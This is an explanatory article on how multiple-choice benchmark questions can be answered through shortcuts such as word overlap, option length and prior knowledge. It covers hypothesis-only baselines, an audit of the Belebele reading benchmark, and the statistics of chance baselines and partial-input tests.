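# Testing whether multiple-choice benchmark questions can be answered by shortcuts: word overlap, bag-of-words classifiers and hidden passages

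## What a shortcut is and why benchmark builders look for one

A multiple-choice benchmark is a set of questions with fixed answer options that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. It is easy to score, since a program can compare the system's choices with the correct ones and nobody has to judge written answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models and found that 40% used multiple choice for at least some questions. But the right answer is always among the options, so a system can sometimes pick it without the ability that the builders wanted to measure. The problem is clearest in reading comprehension, because the builders state that the answer should come from a passage that accompanies the question.

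### A specimen item

An item is one test question and everything that comes with it, which in reading comprehension means a passage and a set of answer options. The following item is invented, but the history in it is real.

> In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind treated twelve sailors who had scurvy. He divided them into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The two men who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The navy waited more than forty years before it issued lemon juice to its crews.
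>
> What did Lind learn about treating scurvy?
>
> A. Salted meat prevented the disease.
> B. The men who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest.
> C. Fresh air helped most patients.
> D. Rest worked better than medicine.

Option B is the key, the option scored as correct. The other three are distractors, wrong options meant to tempt a reader who has not understood the passage. With four options, the chance level, or the accuracy expected from random guessing, is 25%.

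The item writer intended readers to answer by connecting three sentences. The sailors had scurvy, and each pair received a different remedy. The reader has to infer that the two men in the third sentence were one of those pairs, so the fruit was their remedy and scurvy was what they recovered from. There are at least three ways to reach B without making these connections.

One shortcut is to match words. All nine words of option B occur in the passage, eight of them in an unbroken run. Option A shares only "the" with the passage, option D only "than", and option C nothing. A program that counts shared words would choose B without understanding them. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, call this simple matching. They also describe a related shortcut. If a question begins with "when" and the passage contains a single date, a system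 can return the date and ignore the rest of the question.

Another shortcut is to pick the option that stands out. Option B is the most detailed of the four and has nine words, while each distractor has five. People who write exams for humans have long known about this. NCCPA (2021), the body that certifies physician assistants in the United States, warns item writers that examinees can choose the longest and most detailed option without reading any of the item. According to *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, keys tend to be long because the writer keeps adding detail until nobody can dispute that the answer is right. The benefit to human examinees seems modest. In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, students averaged 66% on items whose longest option was the key and 62% on items without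 that flaw, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. A trained classifier can apply the same rule to every item, so the student results are probably a poor guide to how much a machine could gain.

An option can also stand out by its content. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, gives the example of a list that contains styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A solver who has not seen the question may pick the soda can because it is the only drink.

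The third shortcut is to know the answer already. Many people have heard that citrus fruit cures scurvy, and the fact also appears in the training data of any language model trained on a large part of the web. Such a solver needs the question and the options but not the passage. Unlike the other two shortcuts, this one uses real knowledge of the subject, which is what a quiz on the history of medicine would be meant to test.

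A shortcut is a cue that lets a model pick the correct answer without the ability the question is meant to test. The same cue can be a shortcut in one benchmark and legitimate in another, depending on what the builders say they are measuring.

### What a score is evidence for

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 four-option items, and 400 of them contain a shortcut that some system has learned to use. The system guesses on the other 600. Its expected score is 400 correct answers from the shortcuts plus 150 from guessing, or 55%. A second system that understands the passages of 400 items and guesses on the rest has the same expected score. The score alone does not distinguish the two systems, so anyone who reports 55% as a measure of reading comprehension is assuming that the system resembles the second one.

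Psychologists call an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as comprehension or anxiety, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the construct it is said to measure. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), distinguished two main threats to it. A test can be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct, or its scores can depend on things unrelated to the construct. He called one form of the second threat "construct-irrelevant easiness". His examples, which fit the specimen item well, are extraneous clues that let some people answer correctly and a reading passage that some of them already know. Both make scores too high for the people who benefit. Messick was writing about human examinees, but his argument applies to machines with little change.

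Messick also held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test or dataset itself. A correct answer to the item about Lind is evidence that a solver can match words or knows something about scurvy, but it is weak evidence that the solver understood the passage. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity.

Such cues become a practical problem when somebody relies on the score outside the benchmark. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "shortcut" for a rule that a system learns from such cues and that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The paper describes laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences of colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint,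 and the apparent ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for odour. The paper's source for this story is a personal communication, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

Lai and colleagues have more controlled evidence, which covers training as well as testing. They built pairs of identically worded reading questions from an existing dataset. In one version of each pair, they deleted sentences from the passage so that only one person, place or date fitted the question word. In the other, a system had to recognise a paraphrase to find the answer. They then trained systems on different mixtures of the two. BiDAF, a neural reading system from 2017, scored 69% on the paraphrase questions (by F1, a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers) when trained on paraphrase questions alone, and 55% when 90% of the training questions had the shortcut. The systems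 were small by current standards and the datasets were artificial, so the size of the drop may not carry over to present models. Still, the result gives builders a second reason to look for shortcuts if anyone is going to train on their data.

### The hypothesis-only results of 2018

Much of the current practice comes from a related task, natural language inference. A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral), or is definitely not true (contradiction). One of the main datasets, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has roughly 550,000 such pairs. Paid online workers were given a photo caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. The instructions included an example caption about two dogs running through a field. The entailed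 sentence mentioned animals outdoors, the neutral one had puppies running to catch a stick, and the contradiction put the pets on a couch.

The label describes a relation between two sentences. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis has no relation to judge, so it should do about as well as always guessing the most common label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, hid every premise and trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, on the hypotheses alone. FastText treats a text as a bag of words, so it uses which words occur and how often but ignores their order, apart from pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%,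 compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

The cues came from the workers' habits. Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" indicated contradiction. So did "sleeping", since the easiest way to contradict a caption about an activity is to write that the person is asleep. Neutral hypotheses were longer and often added a purpose or a cause. Entailed hypotheses were often the premise with a few words removed. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers picked up some of these habits from the example in the instructions, because it contains several of the same patterns.

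They then split the test set into the pairs that fastText had labelled correctly ("easy") and the rest ("hard"), and ran three of the leading systems of the time on both parts. The best system scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such systems relied heavily on the cues. That seems right, though 72.7% is still far above the third that guessing would give, so the systems must have been using something else as well. The hard part also consists of the pairs on which the cues misled fastText, so a system that had partly learned the same cues would lose points there that it might not lose on pairs without cues.

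Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached a similar result independently and over a wider range. They trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets, and in six of them it beat the rule of always naming the most common label. On SNLI it scored 69.0%. This network took account of word order, and it did only two points better than fastText, which suggests that most of the signal lay in individual words and short phrases. To find them, the authors calculated for each word *w* and label *l* the proportion

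p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*),

that is, the share of the hypotheses containing the word that carry the label. With three equally common labels, an uninformative word would come out near 0.33. In their SNLI count "sleeping" scored 0.88 for contradiction, and "Nobody" scored 1.00, over 52 occurrences.

Single words did not fully explain the network's results. Automatic word replacement had left many of the false hypotheses in one dataset ungrammatical, and the network apparently used this as a cue. On another dataset, which asks whether the participants in an event had certain properties, the network did better than any published system that saw both sentences. It could predict that "Experts were sentient" is likely to be true and "The campaign was sentient" false. Poliak and colleagues regarded this as a different kind of problem, because a system that has learned that campaigns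 are not sentient has learned something about the world.

Gururangan and colleagues also point out that none of this makes any particular pair in SNLI wrong. The fault is in the distribution of examples. A long correct answer is a useful clue only if correct answers tend to be long across the dataset, so much of the checking has to look at many items together.

### The spread to other tasks

The idea had a precedent before 2018. In the Story Cloze task, a system reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings, which makes it a multiple-choice test with one distractor. Both of the 2018 papers cite work from the previous year in which a simple classifier matched or beat the best systems on this task using only the style of the endings, without the story. The 2018 papers showed that the problem was common and provided a check simple enough to run in an afternoon.

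Kaushik and Lipton ran a similar test in the same year by hiding the passages of reading-comprehension datasets. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) found the same problem in an inference dataset whose hypotheses were written by physicians rather than hurried online workers. Without the premises, fastText scored 62.6, compared with 33.3 for always choosing the most common label. The physicians had habits too, such as writing that the patient was fine when they needed a contradiction, which is rarely true in the intensive-care records that supplied the premises.

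The same check still finds problems in new kinds of benchmark. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, withheld the video from six benchmarks of video understanding, and accuracy stayed significantly above chance on all of them. They note that this does not show whether the system used cues in the options, general knowledge or a memory of the test items. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which treats showing the options alone as the multiple-choice counterpart of the hypothesis-only test, however, found no such problem in the four-option questions of LEXam, a legal benchmark, and attributed this to how the options are written. Weak classifiers are also used outside multiple choice. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) uses one with 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the rate of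 punctuation, to test how well a detector of machine-written text could do without reading the text.

Benchmark builders can use three kinds of checks. They can compare the wording of keys and distractors, for example by counting the words each shares with the passage. This would immediately expose option B in the specimen item. They can also train a deliberately weak classifier on many items, which may find cues that nobody thought to count. Finally, they can hide part of the item from a capable solver and see whether it still beats chance. Hiding the passage is the check most likely to catch a solver that answers from prior knowledge about the lemons.

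## One dataset checked from start to finish: Belebele

Belebele is a reading-comprehension benchmark for comparing how well language models understand different languages. It has 900 four-option questions on 488 short passages, all available in 122 language variants (a few languages appear in two scripts). Before releasing it, the builders, most of them at Meta, measured word overlap and trained a weak classifier. They also published the rules they gave the question writers. They don't report testing a capable solver with the passages hidden.

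Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *The BELEBELE Benchmark*, wrote new questions and options for existing passages from FLORES-200. This public collection contains passages from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage that experienced translators had already put into about 200 languages. The team wanted scores to depend on little besides command of the language, so they asked for questions that needed neither outside knowledge nor several steps of reasoning. That choice makes shortcuts harder to avoid. The English passages average 79 words and the options about four, so matching words will often be enough to find the answer to an easy question.

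### Rules for the writers

A language-services company supplied the writers, who worked in five rounds. In each round the builders read a sample of the questions, ran automatic checks on all of them and sent back comments. They also explained to the writers how a machine's approach to such questions differs from a person's, and felt that this improved the data substantially. They report no figures for individual rounds, so others can't check this.

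The paper includes a shortened list of eight rules, and five of them bear on shortcuts:

- Most or all of the options should be plausible enough that the test-taker has to read the whole passage.
- If the key copies the passage word for word, at least some distractors should do so too.
- Across the dataset, some answers should copy the passage and others should be in the writer's own words.
- The question should not repeat entire phrases from the passage.
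- Nobody should be able to answer without reading the passage, and the passage should be all that anyone needs.

The other three rules deal with ambiguity, double negatives, and words such as "very" or "the most". None of the eight covers length, although the builders later measured it. The rule about needing the passage is probably the hardest to follow, because a writer cannot easily tell whether a language model could answer the question without it. It is easier to see whether a distractor copies the passage.

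One published item illustrates what the builders intended. Its passage explains that flight helped insects escape enemies and find food and mates. Most insects can also fold their wings back along the body, which gives them more small places to hide. The question asks what the ability to fold the wings back increases, and the options are "Food supply", "Hiding spaces", "Finding mates" and "Flight speed".

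The correct answer is "Hiding spaces". Neither word occurs in the passage, which has "hide" and "places". "Food" and "mates" do occur, so a program that counts exact matches would choose a wrong answer. According to Bandarkar and colleagues, a reader has to understand three sentences to rule out the wrong answers with confidence. But a solver that never saw the passage might still answer correctly by reasoning that an insect with folded wings takes up less room.

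### Six lexical features

The automatic checks used six features of the wording, most of them based on lexical overlap, the words or runs of words that two texts share. The builders counted shared runs of one to four words (n-grams). The single-word overlap for the insect item is as follows.

| Feature | Shortcut it could expose | Result for the insect item |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overlap between option and passage | Choosing the option whose words appear in the passage | Key 0, two distractors 1 each |
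| 2. Overlap between option and question | Choosing the option that echoes the question | None for any option |
| 3. Whether the option overlaps with a sentence that also overlaps with the question | Finding the sentence the question alludes to and taking the answer from it | The closest sentence contains no word from any option |
| 4. How often keys, compared with distractors, overlap with the question | As for feature 2 | None for any option |
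| 5. Overlap between the key and other options, compared with overlap between distractors | Narrowing the choice to options that resemble each other | No shared words |
| 6. Length in words and characters | Choosing the longest or shortest option | Two words each |

Features 2 and 4 look almost the same. One may measure how much overlap there is and the other whether there is any, but Bandarkar and colleagues do not explain the difference.

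The Belebele team used the features to decide whether a round of writing was good enough, to discard individual questions, and to compare Belebele with other datasets. They discarded about 20% of the questions in the last round. If all 900 questions they kept came from that round, the writers must have delivered about 1,125.

The builders do not say how much overlap was too much, or whether one bad feature was enough to remove a question. Anyone repeating the procedure would need to know these rules, because most of the features describe a tendency across many questions. A correct answer that copies the passage is not a fault in a single question, just as no single sentence pair in SNLI was wrong. The filter must still have used some cut-off for single questions, and a different cut-off would have produced a different dataset.

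### The t-test and the classifier

Bandarkar and colleagues then used t-tests to compare the features of right and wrong answers. A t-test compares the gap between two averages with the scatter in the data. The resulting p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two groups did not really differ. They found no sign of a difference in the final Belebele questions (p = 0.81). For MCTest, a multiple-choice reading dataset from 2013, p was below 0.01.

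The contrast with MCTest is less impressive than it looks, because the builders had already used the same features to throw out a fifth of the questions in the last round, and MCTest had not gone through that filter. A dataset will tend to look balanced on the features its builders balanced it on. The p-value of 0.81 is good evidence that the filter worked as intended, but it is not an independent test of the remaining questions.

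The builders also trained a logistic regression on bags of words. This simple classifier multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the results. Its best accuracy on Belebele was 0.28, where guessing would give 0.25. That is about 252 correct answers out of 900, or 27 more than guessing should produce, which is close to the most that luck could plausibly explain. It reached 0.44 on MCTest, which shows that this kind of classifier can find shortcuts in a dataset that has them.

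### Gaps in the account

The single reported p-value, 0.81, is hard to interpret because it might be an average, the result of a combined test, or the result for one feature. Five of the six features involve overlap, which the builders measured at four n-gram lengths. Adding the two measures of length makes 22 possible comparisons. Even in a dataset without shortcuts, about one of the 22 should have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

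If the builders first merged the features into one score, opposite tendencies could have cancelled out. For example, keys might be longer than distractors but share fewer words with the passage. A t-test also compares only averages, while the stated aim was to show that the distributions did not differ. If half the keys were much longer than their distractors and the other half much shorter, the averages could match, but a solver that always picked the option with the most unusual length would do very well.

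The description of the classifier has a larger gap. Bandarkar and colleagues report the same accuracies, 0.28 and 0.44, in two versions of the paper but describe the classifier's inputs differently. The inputs include the bags of words in one version but only the "low-level features", meaning the overlap and length measures, in the other.

The difference affects how to interpret the score of 0.28. If the classifier was given only the features, a score near chance was to be expected, because the filter had just removed the patterns it was trained to find. If the classifier was given the words themselves, it could have found cues that the filter did not target, such as particular words that occur mostly in keys. But if it was trained on Belebele alone, it had to estimate weights for a large vocabulary from at most 900 questions, and it may have missed cues that a larger training set would have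 revealed. The builders do not say which questions they trained it on, whether they kept those separate from the test questions, or how they presented the passage and the question to it.

The reported tests also seem to cover only the English questions. Translators worked without machine translation, and a second person proofread every text. The translators had to follow the existing translation of the passage on names, dates and units, even where they disagreed with it. If a Hungarian passage used "Jesus" instead of the usual "Jézus", the question and options had to use it too. This keeps each item consistent, but the lexical features can still differ between languages.

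The insect item shows how they can change. All four English options have two words. In Portuguese the key, "Esconderijos", is the shortest option at one word, while the distractors have two or three. The English distractor "Food supply" shares "food" with the passage, but the Portuguese passage has "alimento" and the option has "comida", so that match disappears. The distractor about finding mates gains a match, because the verb "encontrar" has the same form in the passage and the option. Neither this one item nor the English t-test can show whether Portuguese keys are shorter on average. Repeating the counts would be simple for most of the other 121 versions, but languages such as Thai, which do not put spaces between words, would first need a rule for what counts as a word.

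### Later scores

To estimate human performance, four of the dataset's creators each answered about 30 English questions and averaged 97.6%. In the original paper, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored highest in English, at 90.9%, but averaged only 48.0% across all the language variants. The highest average was 60.2%, from XLM-V, a much smaller multilingual model. The English version therefore had little room for improvement from the start, and most later interest has been in other languages.

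Many of those languages are still hard for small models. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scores 87.6% in English, 30.7% in Yoruba and 29.6% in Wolof. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in the models it tested, which scored about 85% to 90% in English and less than 32% in Yoruba.

In *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (2026), further training on Tajik raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the Tajik version from 57.9% to 69.3%. A 0.6-billion-parameter model stayed at 30.9% after similar training and chose the same answer letter on 55% of the questions. Its developers saw no evidence that it understood Tajik questions, which is sensible given that its score was only a few points above chance.

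Reports cover different sets of language variants, so their averages are often not comparable. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers 80 variants and leaves out 42 for which the developers had not optimised the model. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) gives an average of 83.0% over 28 European variants for a Polish project's model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have published Belebele scores for their current models.

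Developers draw fairly strong conclusions from these scores. The Bielik team took its model's score of 83.0% as confirmation of robust reading comprehension. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a compressed version of the model that scored 78.0%, and its developers concluded that compression had preserved the ability to retrieve information from context. That conclusion assumes the model found its answers in the passages. If it could answer many of the questions from memory, the score would be much weaker evidence of retrieval.

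### The run that is missing

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a run of Belebele with only the passages hidden. A year before Belebele appeared, *Possible Stories* (2022), a dataset of commonsense questions about short stories, had tested a trained model without the passage, without the question, and with the options alone. It reported the results even though accuracy without the passage was relatively high. Hiding the passage in Belebele would only require deleting the first line of the prompt that the Belebele paper used for several models.

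Bandarkar and colleagues considered whether the questions could be answered without the passage, but they tested this through lexical overlap. Word counts can show that a key repeats words from the question or is longer than the distractors, but not that a model can answer from its training why insects fold their wings. The logistic regression would have missed this too, because it contained no information about insects. More capable models may not even need the question. *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* reports that commercial language models, shown only the answer options, did better on five reading-comprehension benchmarks than always choosing the most common answer.

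Prior knowledge is a realistic worry for Belebele because its passages are factual and came from public websites and FLORES, a public translation benchmark. Belebele's builders warned that BLOOMZ, one of the models they tested, had an unfair advantage because its developers had trained it on FLORES translations.

There is some indirect evidence in the other direction. The builders trained three multilingual models on 67,500 English multiple-choice questions from other datasets, including MCTest, and tested them on every variant of Belebele. In Tibetan, the models scored between 23.7% and 24.9%, about what guessing would give. If they had learned from MCTest to prefer long options, and if that habit worked on Belebele, they might have beaten chance without understanding any Tibetan. In Jingpho, a language of Myanmar that uses the Latin alphabet, they scored between 29.1% and 32.1%, perhaps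 because they could match names and numbers or recognise a few words. This is weak evidence, since the models may have processed Tibetan script so badly that they could not use even simple cues. It also doesn't show what a model could answer from prior knowledge in a language it reads well.

A high score without the passages would matter more for some uses of Belebele than for others. A model that answers a Yoruba question from memory must still have understood the question and the options in Yoruba, so its score is still some evidence that it knows the language, which is what Belebele was mainly meant to measure. The same score would be poor evidence that the model can read a Yoruba text and learn something from it.

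## Deciding what to hide and what score counts as chance

A score on Belebele with the passages hidden would be hard to interpret unless researchers had already decided what baseline to compare it with and how far above that baseline a score must be to indicate a flaw in the dataset. Researchers who make these choices after seeing the score can often find a comparison that makes the dataset look good.

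### Partial-input tests

In a partial-input test, the solver has to choose an option after seeing only part of each item. The table lists the main versions and applies each to the James Lind item, where the correct answer was that the men who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest.

| Test | What the solver sees | Fault that a high score can reveal | The Lind item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | Question and options | Prior knowledge, or cues in the question and options, can replace reading | Many people know that citrus fruit cures scurvy |
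| No question | Passage and options | Only the key agrees with the passage, so the question adds nothing | Only B agrees with the passage |
| Options only | Options | The key stands out by its length, detail or content | B is the longest option |
| One sentence | Question, options and one sentence of the passage | The solver can find the answer without connecting sentences | The third sentence contains almost all of B |
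| Letters only | Passage and the letters A to D, without the question or the text of the options | Keys fall more often in some positions than in others | One item cannot show this |

Papers use different names for these tests. Piercy and colleagues call their letters-only run "no question", because it hides both the question and the options. Other tasks require hiding different parts. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied Winograd schemas, sentences in which a solver has to decide which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", they deleted both nouns in one test and kept only "because it is too large" in another. Neither fragment makes sense by itself, so a score well above chance over many sentences suggests a shortcut.

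A high score on partial input does not always mean an item is bad. According to *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), a model that sees only the options sometimes infers the missing question and then answers it, which takes real skill. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) adds that a successful partial-input run shows that a cue exists, but not that models use it when they see the whole item.

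Builders also have to decide what to replace the hidden part with. Piercy and colleagues found little difference between deleting the video and showing a black screen, with scores within 4.1 points of each other on all six video benchmarks. Another option is to swap parts between items. In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Mantha (2026) paired each question with another question's options, and his classifier's accuracy fell to chance. This control tests the solver more than the dataset, since it shows that the classifier had been using the question.

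The program that scores the answers can affect the result more than the choice of what to hide or what score to count as chance. On QBench-Video, one of the video benchmarks, guessing would score 37.3%, but the official scoring program gave a run without the video 17.3%. The model had put 562 of its 868 answers in parentheses, which the program did not accept. A more tolerant program gave the same run 50.8%, so a builder who relied on the official score would have missed that the model could beat guessing without the video.

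### Trivial rules

Uniform guessing scores 1/*k* on items with *k* options. If the number of options varies, chance is the average of 1/*k* over the items, not 1 divided by the average number of options. With equal numbers of two-option and four-option items, for example, chance is 37.5%, whereas dividing 1 by the average of three options gives 33.3%. Mantha's 3,842 test questions include 20 with three options, so he put chance at 25.04%.

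The chance score also depends on the scoring rule. Winograd schemas come in pairs of sentences whose answers differ because of one changed word, such as "large" and "small". Elazar and colleagues gave credit only if a system answered both sentences in a pair correctly, which lowered chance from 50% to 25%. That figure applies if the system guesses independently on each sentence. A system that chose the same noun for both would get half of the individual sentences right and none of the pairs.

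A solver can often beat uniform guessing without understanding anything. If 310 of 1,000 correct answers are in position C, always choosing C scores 31%. Shuffling the options largely removes this advantage, but choosing the longest option can still beat guessing. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the four-option questions in WMDP-bio, a benchmark of hazardous biological knowledge. Options such as "All of the above" are also correct most of the time. On the datasets in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021), however, choosing the longest answer or the most common label did about as well as guessing. It makes sense to try several rules on a new dataset because it is hard to predict which will work.

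Such collections of rules date back to at least 2015, when *MovieQA*, a benchmark of questions about films, included a "Hasty Student" baseline. It ignores the story and chooses the longest option, the shortest, the one with the most unusual length, the one most or least like the others, or the one most like the question. Piercy and colleagues used five similar rules. Mantha tried a different rule, choosing the option that was most often correct in the training questions. It scored 28.1% because medical exams reuse the same answers.

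The score of the best of these rules is a fairer baseline than 1/*k*. A model that scores 40% on WMDP-bio is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but it does worse than a rule that only measures length, so its score is poor evidence that it knows any biology. The baseline also helps to interpret partial-input tests. On EgoSchema, a video benchmark with five options, a model without the video scored 47.6%, or 27.6 points above guessing, while the best of the five rules scored 9.7 points above guessing. Simple cues of the kind these rules detect could therefore explain up to about a third of the model's margin over guessing.

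If the longest option is correct 42% of the time, the dataset is flawed, even if a model scores no higher than 42% without the passage. Builders should therefore report both the 1/*k* level and the score of the best such rule.

The best rule's score is also partly luck, because Piercy and colleagues chose the best of the five rules separately for each benchmark. They describe the result as an upper bound on what these rules can extract. On the 454 questions of Perception Test, the best rule beat chance by 4.1 points, while the best of five independent guessers would beat chance by about 2.5 points on average. Choosing the rule on one half of the items and scoring it on the other half would remove this advantage. Ties also need a convention. If two options are equally long and one of them is correct, Piercy and colleagues give the rule half a point, so that it gains nothing from the order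 of the options.

### The 0.28 on Belebele

A solver that only guesses will rarely score exactly 25%. The standard error measures how far its score would typically stray. For a guesser with probability *p* of being right on each of *n* independent items, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The weak classifier in the Belebele paper scored 0.28 on 900 four-option questions. With *p* = 0.25, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/900) = 0.0144. The score is therefore *z* = (0.28 − 0.25)/0.0144 = 2.1 standard errors above chance. Random guessing would give a score at least that far from chance, above or below, about 4% of the time, so the result is narrowly significant by the usual 5% standard.

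Rounding alone could reverse that conclusion. A reported 0.28 could mean anywhere from 248 to 256 correct answers, and significance at the 5% level requires at least 251.

A bigger problem is that 0.28 may be the best of several results. Bandarkar and colleagues call it "the best the naïve model could achieve", which could mean that they tried several versions of the classifier and reported the highest score. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that anyone who reports the best of *t* attempts should compare it with the best of *t* random guessers. If *F* is the probability that one guesser gets fewer than *x* items right, the probability that at least one of *t* independent guessers gets *x* or more is

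1 − *F*^*t*.

For 252 correct answers out of 900, this probability is about 2% for one guesser, 10% for five and 20% for ten. The best of ten guessers would average about 27.2%. If the Belebele team tried ten versions of its classifier, a best score of 0.28 would be unremarkable. The calculation somewhat overstates the chance of a high score by luck, because it assumes the guessers are independent, and versions of one classifier tend to make the same mistakes.

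The best of several random guessers is more likely to score well above chance on a small dataset. According to *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), if ten random classifiers each answer 273 two-option items, there is a better than one-in-three chance that at least one scores above 55%. Yauney and Mimno tested six language models on 16 small tasks with up to 200 prompts each. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 it did not beat the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts.

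Questions that share a passage are another complication. The formula for the standard error treats the 900 questions as independent, but they belong to 488 passages, most of which have two questions. A classifier that reacts to certain words may do well or badly on both questions about a passage. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard correction from survey sampling, the design effect

DEFF = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1),

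where *m* is the average number of questions per passage and *ρ* is the correlation between scores on questions that share one. The standard error grows by the square root of DEFF. For Belebele *m* is 1.84, so a correlation of about 0.15 would be enough to bring *z* below the 1.96 needed for significance. Even a perfect correlation would leave it at about 1.5.

The true correlation is unknown, but another reading test gives some idea of its size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for an Anthropic model on RACE-H, a set of English exam questions with about three per passage. The standard error was 0.46 points treating the questions as independent and 0.51 points allowing for shared passages. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.09, which would leave Belebele's *z* at about 2.0. This is only a rough guide, because the classifier in the Belebele paper is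 a very different kind of solver. Anyone with the individual answers could instead estimate the error directly by repeatedly resampling whole passages and recalculating the score, as Piercy and colleagues did with videos.

Shared passages probably matter less here than the possible choice among several classifiers. Either way, 0.28 is weak evidence of a shortcut.

### From accuracy to a share of items

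Statistical significance says little about how many items are at fault. Suppose that a shortcut solves a share *s* of the items and that the solver guesses evenly among the *k* options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*. Solving for *s* gives the correction for guessing:

*s* = (*a* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*).

For Belebele, *s* = 0.03/0.75, or 4%, which is 36 of the 900 questions. For MCTest, an older dataset on which the same kind of classifier scored 44%, *s* = 0.19/0.75, or about 25%. MCTest's share of solvable items is about six times Belebele's, though the raw scores are much closer, at 44% and 28%.

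Exams for people have long used another form of the same correction. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods* describes a rule that gives one point for a right answer and deducts 1/(*k* − 1) points for a wrong one on a question with *k* options. With 252 right and 648 wrong answers, the Belebele classifier would get 252 − 648/3 = 36 points. *MuseBench* (2026) applies the formula to each item and then averages the results, so it also works when the number of options varies.

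The correction's weak point is its assumption that examinees either know the answer or guess blindly. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* notes that critics have long objected to this because many examinees have partial knowledge. Shortcuts can also give partial information. A solver that rules out two of four options on every item and then guesses will score 50%. The formula converts this to a solvable share of 33%, although no item is fully solvable.

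The assumption can also fail in the other direction. On WMDP-bio the length rule scores 42%, so *s* is 23%. But the rule never guesses. It is right on the 42% of items whose key is the longest option and wrong on the rest. The 23% measures how much the rule gains over guessing, and it can't be used to decide which items to remove.

Piercy and colleagues use a different denominator. They divide the model's margin above chance without the video by its margin above chance with it, which gives 45% for EgoSchema. The correction for guessing gives 34.5% for the same run. Their figure measures how much of one model's above-chance performance remains without the video, so it depends on how well that model does with the video. The correction for guessing is more useful to a benchmark builder who wants to know about the items.

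### How many items a check needs

The correction can also be used in reverse to plan a check. If a shortcut solves 5% of four-option items, the solver's expected accuracy is 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.2875. The check has to distinguish this from 0.25. The usual aim is a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real effect 80% of the time. The number of independent items it needs is

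*n* = [(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))/(*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²,

where *p*₀ is the chance level and *p*₁ is the accuracy expected with the shortcut.

| Share solvable by the shortcut | Expected accuracy | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.5% | about 275 |
| 5% | 28.75% | about 1,080 |
| 2% | 26.5% | about 6,620 |

Belebele's 900 questions would give a 73% chance of detecting a 5% share, or less if scores on the same passage are correlated. Many benchmarks are smaller. The formula becomes unreliable for very small benchmarks because it assumes that scores follow a normal curve. *Position* (2025) advises against that assumption for fewer than a few hundred items.

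### Showing that a score is near chance

Builders usually hope to find no shortcut, but a score that is not significantly above chance does not show that there is none. Suppose a no-passage run on 100 four-option items scores 31%. Chance is 25%, with a standard error of 4.3 points, so the result is not significantly above chance. But the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 22% to 40%. At the upper end, the shortcut would solve a fifth of the items, with the rest guessed, so 100 items are too few to rule out a shortcut of that size.

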